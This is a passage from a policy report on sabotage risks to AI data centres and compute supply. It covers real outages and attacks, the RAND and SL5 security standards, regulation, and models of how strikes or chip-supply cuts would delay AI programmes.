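The next Berlin attack with a technological motive was much smaller. In the early hours of 5 October 2026, a fire damaged power lines to a business park in the Marzahn district. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that the grid operator had to disconnect 19 businesses and was supplying them from emergency generators by nine that morning. A previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns (Children of Wrath), said it was targeting three companies because they make products with both civilian and military uses.

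Reutlingen, in south-west Germany, has been affected as well as Berlin. Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026) describes an arson attack on a substation that caused a large night-time blackout there in June.

None of these attacks is known to have stopped an AI data centre. An AI data centre in the area of the January blackout would probably have run on stored fuel for the first day or two, then depended on fuel deliveries in a city where hospitals and care homes also needed help.

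### The Metcalf shooting

In the best-known American case, on 16 April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, which helps supply Silicon Valley. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days and the damage came to more than $15 million. Nobody has been charged. In 2015 an official at the Department of Homeland Security said there was some indication that an insider was responsible.

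A shooting at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 had a much worse effect on customers, leaving about 45,000 homes and businesses without power, some for four days. The amount of equipment damaged is therefore a poor guide to how many people lose power, which depends largely on whether other lines can carry the load.

### Violence and lawful protest

No peacetime attack in 2025 or 2026 is known to have shut down a data centre. At least one serious plot came earlier. In 2021 a US court sentenced Seth Pendley, a Texan, to ten years in prison for planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. The FBI arrested him after he tried to get explosives from an undercover agent.

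Recent violence has been aimed at people. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data-centre project, and left a note that read "No data centers". That same week, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two attacks don't establish a trend, but they are a good reason for security plans to cover staff and local officials as well as buildings.

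Most opposition to data centres is lawful. Residents speak at planning meetings, vote against councillors and go to court. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Lawful protest has probably held up far more American computing capacity than violence, but it isn't sabotage, however much delay it causes. Companies that treat protesters as suspects may miss the few people who are dangerous.

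### The Daejeon fire

Accidents are better evidence of what losing a building or its cooling can do, because investigators often publish the causes and costs. On 26 September 2025 a fire started at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries without having properly cut off the power. The fire took 709 government systems out of service, and restoring them all took 95 days, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*.

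The fire directly damaged only a small share of those systems. An early count in Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems* lists 96 damaged systems and 551 that staff shut down as a precaution.

The centre first put the damage at 59.7 billion won. South Korea's audit agency later put it at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million) including social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The auditors found that two unlicensed subcontractors had done the battery work. Five months before the fire, an official had refused a safety inspection on the grounds that the server rooms were a security zone.

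The systems had very little redundancy. *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026) reports that only 54 of the 709 systems had disaster recovery and that staff used it for just seven of them. Of 690 backups, 237 were in the same room as the originals.

Even an off-site backup may not restore a service quickly. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* distinguishes a standby server, which can take over at once, from a copy of the data, which can't be used until engineers find machines to run it on.

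The worst permanent loss was the G-Drive, where civil servants kept their work files. It had no backup, so all 858 terabytes were lost. Asia Business Daily reports that about 191,000 people were affected and that the drive was too large and its storage too slow for an external copy. A year later the government announced that it would run its 76 most important systems at two separate centres and aim to restore service within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

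### The CME cooling failure

On the evening of 27 November 2025, trading stopped at CME, one of the world's largest futures and options exchanges, because the cooling had failed at its data centre near Chicago. Temperatures inside passed 38°C despite cold weather. The halt lasted about ten hours and affected trading in oil, gold and US government debt around the world. There is no reliable public total for the losses.

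CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because the available information suggested that the outage would be short, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*. Switching sites is itself disruptive, so waiting may have looked reasonable. Saboteurs could benefit from the same hesitation, since victims seldom know at first how long repairs will take.

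CyrusOne, which runs the building, blamed human error. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* reports that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for preparing the cooling towers for freezing weather. The problems began about 12 hours before the outage, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), so there was time to prepare the backup site. CyrusOne later added backup cooling.

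Overheating has since interrupted other services. In May 2026 it disabled part of an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Amazon moved traffic to its other zones, but ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was still disrupted for more than five hours. On 20 November, CoreWeave, which rents out AI accelerators, switched off some of its computing capacity to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *Cooling issue in US-EAST-15A* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's status notice.

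### The Virginia disconnections

On 10 July 2024 a part failed on a power line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The fault caused several brief dips in voltage. In response, 60 data centres (Data Center Dynamics' count) switched to backup power, and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts. Most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours.

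The backup systems worked as intended, and NERC reports no damage to the grid. But supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, so the sudden fall in demand raised both the frequency and the voltage. The frequency settled within about four minutes, and operators brought the voltage back down.

A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure on another Virginia line led data centres to drop about 3,800 megawatts of demand, just under 4% of the regional grid's total. It was the largest event of this kind that PJM, the grid's operator, had experienced. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Its engineers say the data centres should have stayed connected because the grid's protection had worked correctly. NERC expects to set rules on such disconnections in 2027.

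Both failures were accidental and did little harm, but they show that backup power can protect each data centre while making the grid less stable for other users.

### Replacing transformers and generators

A new large transformer takes years to arrive. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Large diesel generators commonly took 18 months to two years to arrive. Manufacturers build big transformers to order, and data centre construction is one of the reasons for the queue.

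These figures are for new orders, but recovery from an attack is usually much faster. Repairs at Metcalf took 27 days. A utility can repair a damaged transformer, install a spare or borrow one, and can often reroute power in the meantime.

American utilities share spare transformers through several schemes. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program must sell a spare to any member that loses a substation to terrorism, but only if the president has declared an emergency, so a local arson attack might not qualify. Grid Assurance stores transformers in warehouses for utilities that pay a subscription. Utilities also lend each other repair crews under mutual-aid agreements.

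A spare transformer has to match the site's voltage and layout, and moving one that weighs hundreds of tonnes can take weeks. In a 2012 trial of lighter, more adaptable designs, the US government and its partners moved three transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week.

Utility schemes may not cover a transformer that belongs to the data centre. Its owner can keep a spare or use the same model at several sites, so that one spare serves all of them. Generators and chillers are easier to rent, and CyrusOne rented temporary cooling in November 2025. The operator of a 1,000-megawatt site would struggle to find enough of either, though.

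### Why cable breaks and fires are hard to classify

Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the roughly 150 to 200 faults that undersea cables suffer worldwide each year. An anchor does the same damage whether the crew dragged it on purpose or failed to notice that it had dropped, so investigators have to work out what the crew knew, using the ship's course and speed, the state of its equipment and the crew's messages.

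In January 2025 Sweden seized the cargo ship *Vezhen* on suspicion of sabotage after a cable to Latvia broke in the Baltic Sea. The prosecutor soon concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the break. In another Baltic case, Finland charged the captain and two officers of the tanker *Eagle S* over damage in December 2024 to a power cable and four telecommunications cables. They denied wrongdoing, and in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over events in international waters. The court did not decide whether the damage was deliberate.

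On land, diggers often cut cables by accident, and thieves looking for copper cut others. According to an article on longform.social, the Uptime Institute found that outages linked to fibre and connectivity were more than double the 2020–2025 average. The increase could reflect growing dependence on outside networks, and it isn't evidence of more sabotage.

It can also be hard to tell whether a fire was deliberate. Batteries, electrical faults, broken equipment and human error can all start one in a data centre, and researchers at Texas A&M University (2026) found that these causes often overlap. When a fire damaged part of a substation in central Berlin on 7 September 2026, police had to investigate whether it was a crime or a technical fault, according to News.at's *Umspannwerk in Berlin nach Feuer beschädigt* (2026). The city's recent history made arson easy to suspect, but police still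 needed evidence from the site to establish the cause.

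## Security standards, their cost and who pays

Most attempts to specify how much security an AI developer needs start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on the theft of model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

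### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A second login step, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Two-person approval for sensitive code, hourly searches for intruders |
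| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how much data can leave, a 24-hour wait before sensitive code changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises quickly. At SL3, no more than 20 people can copy the weights, and the security team has at least two dozen members or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At SL4, the team has about 100 members.

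The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a strong state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

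### How much of this helps against sabotage

RAND studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and left out integrity and availability, though it calls them important. Many of its measures would also hinder saboteurs, who need access just as thieves do. Two-person approval, limits on access and checks on suppliers make it harder to plant malicious code. At SL3 the developer also frequently compares its security software with a protected reference copy, or "gold image". RAND notes that developers could extend this method to protect the integrity of the rest of the system.

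Other measures work only against theft. Weights are so large that stealing them can take years under a strict limit on outgoing data, but someone who wants to corrupt or delete them doesn't need to take anything out. One arrangement that RAND accepts at SL3 lets authorised users run any code on the weights, as long as little data leaves. To guard against sabotage, the developer would also have to stop that code from changing the stored weights.

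A few security measures could make sabotage more damaging. SL5 rules out any way of recovering a lost encryption key, because a thief could exploit it. But if a saboteur destroyed every copy of the key, the weights would be lost too. RAND also puts security well ahead of availability at SL5, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

Limits on outgoing data also complicate backups. RAND suggests that at SL4, the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. At that rate, sending one full copy to another site over the network would take about 20 years. Staff would have to move backups on encrypted disks, and several people would have to approve each copy.

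RAND's levels also barely cover recovery from an attack. A developer could meet SL4 in full without a tested plan for coping with the loss of a building. The backup tools at SL1 are for replacing compromised devices and accounts, not for restoring a model or restarting a training run. RAND leaves out data poisoning because it is seldom a step in stealing weights, and RAND's physical measures are meant to keep intruders out rather than to maintain the power supply.

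### Work on the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for developers close to fully automating their own AI research.

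The draft covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and notes that states may want to prevent a rival from gaining such capabilities. It allows only tested and signed code to run on the systems that hold the weights. Outside data must be kept in a separate area until it passes screening for poisoned or otherwise malicious content. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

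Availability gets much less attention. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds to a US government catalogue of security controls, but not to the catalogue's chapters on contingency planning and incident response. Later versions are meant to build on existing government standards that include those subjects, so the gap may be temporary.

Some of the draft's measures for secrecy also make a system easier to disrupt. Every link between sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. But the link fails if either device does. If each device is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, the link is down about 0.2% of the time, or roughly 18 hours a year instead of 9 with one device. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these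 devices as an open question.

Each group of machines with direct access to the weights must also be inside one building. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites. A run confined to one building is easier to guard against spies, but one fire or drone strike could stop it. They adapt their building standards from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which are mainly meant to prevent entry and eavesdropping.

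RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that protects the secrecy and integrity of finished models, and says operators could build it today with proven technology. RAND was less optimistic in 2024, but this task is easier because a data centre that only runs finished models can be much more restrictive than one where researchers constantly change code. RAND has also extended its security levels to protect research ideas, which is again about secrecy.

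The US standards agency, NIST, is also working on guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026, covers threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. NIST also planned a workshop for that month, and the programme included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and the integrity of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

### What developers say they have reached

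Developers publish little about their actual security level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said this information wasn't publicly available anywhere.

That month Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to prevent theft by most non-state attackers, but not by sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 for models with particular dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show which levels the company has achieved. No leading developer is publicly known to have claimed SL5.

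Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic for contributing. They note that this doesn't imply endorsement, and it isn't evidence that either company meets the draft. Outsiders know even less about how well the companies protect against sabotage, because their public commitments are mostly about the theft of model weights.

### Why a company may spend too little

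A company can rationally reject a security measure that its government would want. In an example with invented numbers, a control slows a developer's cluster by 2%, so the developer loses 365 × 0.02, or about 7 days of computing a year. Without the control, there is a 5% chance each year that the developer will lose 60 days of computing to sabotage. The control removes that risk completely, which saves an average of 0.05 × 60, or 3 days a year.

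A developer that cares only about its average output should refuse the control, since it would lose 7 days to save 3. It would break even only if the yearly chance of sabotage were about 12%, or if it lost about 146 days to an attack. The 2% slowdown is within the range for real controls, as experimental methods for catching faulty calculations slowed small training runs by about 1% to 7%.

A government might weigh the same numbers differently. Suppose the developer is 45 days ahead of a foreign rival. With the control, its lead shrinks to about 38 days but is safe from this kind of attack. Without it, the developer has a 95% chance of keeping the full 45 days and a 5% chance of falling 15 days behind. The average lead without the control is longer, at 42 days, but a government that mainly wants to avoid falling behind may reasonably prefer the smaller, safer lead.

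This reasoning depends on the size of the lead. If the developer were only five days ahead, the control would put it two days behind. A government that demands security however long it delays development could therefore lose the advantage it wants to protect.

An AI developer doesn't bear all the harm from sabotage. Its customers and the armed forces may depend on its models, and the developer has no reason to consider their losses unless a contract or law makes it pay for them. It also has a reason to keep its machines running after a suspicious event. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that decisions about containing an attack are harder for AI data centres because every hour offline wastes expensive computing time.

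### Public duties

Lee's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the United States mostly treated AI data centres like any others, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. NIST guidance binds private companies only if a law or contract requires them to follow it.

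Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and unauthorised modification. This requirement covers an important kind of sabotage, but not the loss of a data centre. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of that size.

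After the Metcalf shooting, US federal regulators ordered grid companies to identify their most critical substations and plan how to protect them from physical attacks. The rule doesn't apply to the data centres those substations supply.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The requirement is meant to prevent large-scale harm from AI, and the voluntary code that explains how to comply focuses on theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

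Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, is more useful against sabotage. It requires cloud companies and data-centre providers to manage risks from any cause, including physical damage, and to have backups and disaster recovery plans. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. But the directive's definition of a data-centre service excludes sites that a company runs only for itself, so a developer's own training cluster may not be covered. A separate EU directive on critical infrastructure names sabotage as a risk but exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties, largely because NIS2 covers that sector.

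Britain declared data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in 2024, which brought government support but no new legal duties. Regulations from 2018 already required cloud companies to manage security risks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend such duties to data centres. Its threshold is 1 megawatt for sites that serve other companies and 10 megawatts for sites that a company runs for itself, so unlike NIS2 it would clearly cover a large private training cluster. Most of these duties need further regulations before they apply.

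Russia has given the state much stronger powers over private operators. Besides the August 2026 decree on taking over the administration of poorly protected facilities, another decree requires private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information services, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Operators have 10 days to set the capacity aside and can use it until a government body asks for it. They must then hand it over within 24 hours.

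The 10% reserve could keep important public services running after an attack, but it creates no new capacity. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity was already in use. The reserve would therefore take up roughly all the spare capacity, leaving little for companies that had lost a data centre.

| Measure | Binding? | Coverage of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
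| US, NIST draft | No | Draft analysis of threats and gaps |
| California, frontier AI law | Yes, for the largest developers | Changes to unreleased weights |
| EU, AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | Model and infrastructure, for safety reasons |
| EU, NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Broad, including recovery, but may miss private training clusters |
| UK, 2018 regulations | Yes, for cloud companies | Disruption of cloud services |
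| UK, bill of 2025 | Only once regulations bring it into effect | Broad, including large private sites |
| Russia, August decree | Yes | Poor protection of facilities |
| Russia, capacity decree | Yes | Keeping state-selected services running |

### Who should pay

If a government requires a security control, the developer pays for it first, then passes some of the cost on to customers and investors. This is the simplest arrangement, and it is fair for measures that any responsible company should take. It is less fair when the government wants protection from a foreign state's best hackers, because ordinary companies are not expected to defeat that threat alone.

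Lee recommends that governments focus on incentives for operators. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5, because AI is becoming part of America's economy, defence and critical infrastructure. If so, the public would get much of the benefit and could reasonably share the cost.

Critics can reply that taxpayers shouldn't subsidise some of the world's richest companies, which might have bought the same protection anyway. A government can reduce this problem by paying only the part of the cost that exceeds the company's own benefit. In the earlier example, the control uses up about 4.3 more days of computing a year than it saves. If a day of computing is worth $5 million, again an invented figure, the company needs about $21.5 million a year to break even. It would have a reason to exaggerate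 that amount, so the government would need to see its real costs.

Insurance is unlikely to cover the losses from a major state-backed attack. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An insurer can spread the cost of ordinary failures over many customers, but a state could attack many of those customers at once.

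### Objections to strict standards

Researchers may resent strict security because it slows their work. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the lower levels do, and says popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict SL4 review because it relies on so much outside code. Supporters reply that only the most sensitive systems need these rules. Under the SL5 draft, AI models can still run experiments with unreviewed code in confined environments away from the weights. This would reduce the delays, but researchers whose work needs direct access to the weights would still lose time.

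High fixed costs also favour large companies. A start-up with 50 employees would need 24 security staff to meet SL3, almost half its workforce, whereas a company with 2,000 would need 100, or 5%. Governments can exempt smaller developers, as California does from its strictest duties, or let them rent a secure data centre that someone else runs. Renting makes it cheaper to enter the market, but many developers then depend on the same few buildings, which become more attractive targets.

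Secrecy makes security claims hard to check. A developer has good reasons not to publish details of its security, but it can also use secrecy to hide weak defences. Governments could require outside inspectors to examine the details and publish only whether the developer passed. The SL5 draft currently lets a developer's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification seems much too weak for a standard meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, since the person certifying the building works for the company that wants to use it.

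Another worry is that security rules will give the state control over AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help vetting staff to defend against the strongest states, and that help could give officials a say in whom a company hires. Russia's decrees show how far a government at war may go. Supporters of public duties can point to the European and British approach, in which regulators inspect and fine companies but the owners still run them. Clear legal limits, a right of appeal and an expiry date for emergency powers would make abuse less likely, although a government can remove these safeguards in a crisis.

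## How long sabotage delays an AI programme

How much security is worth buying depends partly on how long an attack would delay an AI programme. A country that loses 90% of its AI chips would need less time to replace them than it took to buy them, because it was already planning to buy many more.

### A simple model of lost computing

Suppose a country's stock of AI computing doubles every T months. An attack destroys a share f of the stock once, and construction then continues as planned. If the original stock counts as 1, the country would have had 2^(t/T) after t months, and now has 2^(t/T) − f. It therefore reaches k times the original stock when 2^(t/T) equals k + f, instead of when it equals k. The difference between those two dates is

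delay = T × log₂(1 + f/k)

With T = 12 and f = 0.9, the country takes about 11 months to regain its original stock (k = 1). But a project that needs four times the original stock (k = 4) is only about 3.5 months late, because the lost chips would have been less than a quarter of the total by then.

A lasting cut in supply can delay a programme much longer than the destruction of existing chips. Suppose the country keeps all its chips, but from now on gets only 10% of the new ones it had planned to install. After two years it has 1.3 times its original stock instead of four times. It takes about 59 months to reach four times, instead of 24. This 35-month delay is ten times as long as the delay from destroying 90% of the existing chips.

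The table gives the delay in months for T = 12.

| Computing needed | One-off loss of 90% | Lasting 90% cut in new supply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 11 | 0 | 40 |
| Twice the original | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Four times the original | 3.5 | 35 | 40 |

The last column doesn't change because the stock is always a tenth of what the country had planned, and growing tenfold takes 40 months at this rate.

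These figures are only illustrative, and the 12-month doubling time is probably too long. Yeh (2026), in *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience*, summarises Stanford University's latest AI Index, which found that AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity doubles about every seven months, and the one-off loss would delay the programme by about 6.5 months at k = 1 and two months at k = 4.

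### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, every chip lasts for ever. In reality, some of the destroyed chips would have been out of date before the country reached a distant goal, so a one-off loss matters even less than the formula implies. A lasting cut matters more. If a tenth of the original chips wore out in the first year, the new chips would only replace them, and the stock wouldn't grow.

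It also leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get the same ability from less computing. They would shorten the delay, but finding them takes experiments, which also need computing.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates when AI models will manage tasks that take a person a month. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Halving every model's time horizon would delay the estimated date by only 0.6 years, but doubling the time it takes for horizons to double would delay it by 4.8 years.

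The 0.6-year delay is one doubling at the rate measured then. The 4.8-year delay equals all the time that remained, about eight doublings, because the slowdown would make them take twice as long. A slowdown causes less delay when the goal is nearer, and METR has since measured much longer time horizons, so the same slowdown would now cause a delay shorter than 4.8 years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to computing, partly because algorithmic progress also depends on computing. Using OpenAI's own projection that growth in its computing will slow, they estimate that models would manage one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Their scenario doesn't involve sabotage, but a lasting cut in chip supply would delay progress in the same way.

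The paper's model assumes that AI can't keep speeding up its own software development without more computing power. The paper describes its experimental evidence for this assumption as limited. If AI systems can do most AI research on the chips they already have, sabotage would cause a much shorter delay.

### A model of military strikes

A more detailed public model estimates how far military strikes on AI computing would set back the United States or China. It first sets the effective computing needed for a very advanced system, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Effective computing counts better algorithms as extra chips. The model then estimates each country's share of global computing by combining a forecast of chip supply with Epoch AI's data on computing clusters. Data on China are sparse, so the model takes China's share from separate estimates of about 14%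 of the world total and lowers it to 9% by the time of the attack.

Another part of the model, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculates how fast algorithms improve with a given amount of computing. The strike model removes some of the computing, reruns the forecast and measures how much later the country reaches the goal.

It has three classes of scenario:

- Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain.
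- Medium strikes hit both at once.
- Maximal strikes also keep destroying new data centres. After an initial loss of 90%, the attacker destroys 90% of the new computing every month.

Destroying between 50% and 90% of existing computing barely changed the overall timeline, for the same reason as in the simple formula. Damaging chip production caused a peak delay almost ten times as long, but it worked best early on and had less effect once the defender had installed most of the chips it needed. Medium strikes didn't raise the peak delay much but remained effective for longer, and maximal strikes caused the longest delays.

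In the model, extensive attacks delay an AI programme by roughly one to five years. No scenario has an attack in the last year before superintelligence causing a delay of more than three years. The main reason is that AI is by then doing much of the research, so algorithms improve too quickly for a chip shortage to hold back progress for long.

The three-year ceiling is therefore only as reliable as that assumption. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this kind of runaway software progress and estimate much longer delays from slower growth in computing. Nobody has yet observed AI research at the stage where the two models' results differ most, so it is better to treat three years as the result of one set of assumptions than as a limit on what sabotage could do.

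The strike model also takes as given how much computing an attack destroys, and doesn't estimate whether the attack would succeed. Its author expects a strike on either country to involve several dozen targets and to be extremely difficult against a nuclear power. Hitting a building also doesn't always destroy the chips inside. Yandex, for example, says its supercomputers survived.

### Whether the defender keeps building

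Both the formula and the strike model assume that the defender keeps building as planned. The paper on the strike model acknowledges that attacks would probably discourage investors and insurers, and that its results describe a government determined to keep racing whatever it costs.

A pause in construction could easily cause a longer delay than the attack itself. In the simple model, if nobody installs new chips for a year after the attack and the original plan then resumes, the delay grows by a full year. The project that needed four times the original stock would be 15.5 months late instead of 3.5. If construction continued but computing capacity doubled every 24 months instead of every 12, the project would be about 31 months late.

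The United States is probably more exposed than China to investors pulling out after an attack, because it relies more on private money. According to Yeh, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out government funding. Private investors can stop paying for data centres if they think the next one might be bombed. The US government could replace their money, but Congress would have to approve very large sums quickly, probably during a war.

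There is a little evidence from the Gulf, where the UAE began to revise its plans for the Stargate campus after Iran's strikes. But an American company can build in Texas instead. It would have fewer alternatives if the attacks were on the United States.

An attack could also make a government spend more on AI. Its leaders might conclude that a rival would take such a risk only if AI were decisive, and so give their programme money, land and electricity that it would never have got in peacetime. The delay could then be shorter than the formula predicts.

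Neither reaction is certain, and which one dominates would probably depend on the size of the attack. A few damaged buildings might produce anger and extra funding. Strikes on dozens of sites would damage the wider economy, and repairs would compete with AI for money, engineers and electrical equipment. The assumption that the defender keeps racing is therefore most doubtful for the largest attacks, which cause the longest delays in the model.

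### Pooling the chips that survive

A government can also reduce the delay by giving most of the surviving chips to one developer. The strike model assumes that the leading company receives 90% of the country's remaining computing capacity and 90% of any built later, and uses all of it for AI research. Before the attack, the company used 37% of its capacity to serve customers.

Suppose the leading company starts with 25% of the country's computing, an invented figure. After serving customers, it has 63% of that left for research, or about 16% of the national total. An attack then destroys 80% of the country's computing, and the government gives the company 90% of what remains, which is 18% of the original total. The company now has slightly more computing for research than before the attack. If the attack had destroyed 90%, the company would have 9%, a fall of a little over 40%.

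In the strike model, pooling almost cancels the delay from medium strikes. When a strike damages only the chip supply chain, pooling can leave the leading company better off than it would have been without an attack.

This is probably too optimistic. Chips in 20 cities can't simply be used as one training cluster, because synchronous training needs a fast network between them. Different companies also use different chips and software, and their engineers would need time to move the work. Pooled chips would be more useful for running many separate experiments than for one huge training run.

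The government would also have to take the chips from their current users. Banks, hospitals and the armed forces will depend more on AI services by then, and other developers would probably go to court. Russia's decree on data-centre capacity shows that a government at war can requisition computing capacity, but the decree covers only 10% of each private site.

Pooling chips after an attack would help a country less if it had already concentrated them, because it would have fewer elsewhere to fall back on. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its chips in huge clusters so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to matching American developers.

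### Why concentrated chip production matters

In both models, the longest delays come from stopping the supply of new chips. A lasting 90% cut would normally be hard to cause, because a buyer who loses one supplier can turn to another. Advanced AI chips are an exception because TSMC makes nearly all of them, according to Yeh's summary of the AI Index.

New factories elsewhere are reducing this dependence only slowly. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* notes that even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final step, which joins the parts of a chip together. A second factory therefore gives little protection until every later step can also be done elsewhere.

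In the simple model, a country that can obtain 10% of its planned chips after losing its main supplier reaches four times its original stock 35 months late. If diversification raises that share to 30%, the delay halves to about 17.5 months.

Production could also stop without any sabotage. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and a blockade could stop exports without damaging any factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they need constant contact with suppliers abroad.

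Anyone who stopped chip production in Taiwan would also harm themselves. China still gets some of its best AI chips from there, legally or through smugglers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that losing Taiwan's chip industry would be an "economic apocalypse", The Straits Times reports. Phones, cars and weapons also need advanced chips, so the damage would reach far beyond AI.

A government can sometimes restrict a rival's supply by legal means. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) forecasts that the United States will keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least six more years, partly because the country controls key points in the chip supply chain and limits exports to China.

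These export controls are the closest thing to a real test of how a lasting cut in computing affects an AI programme, and the results are a reason for caution in estimating delay from the number of chips lost. China has much less computing than the United States, yet the AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and training on the answers of American models may all have helped. A country short of computing can apparently stay close to a leader whose models it can study, although test scores can hide differences in what models can do, and the number of customers a country can serve still depends on its chips.

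### Whether bombing Osirak slowed Iraq

Both models also treat the defender's goal as fixed, but an attack can change how badly a country wants to achieve it. Historians have argued about this for decades in the case of Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor in Iraq. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating.

Supporters of the Osiraq raid say it greatly delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Jeremy Tamsett, who made the most careful case for this view, argued that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult. Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991.

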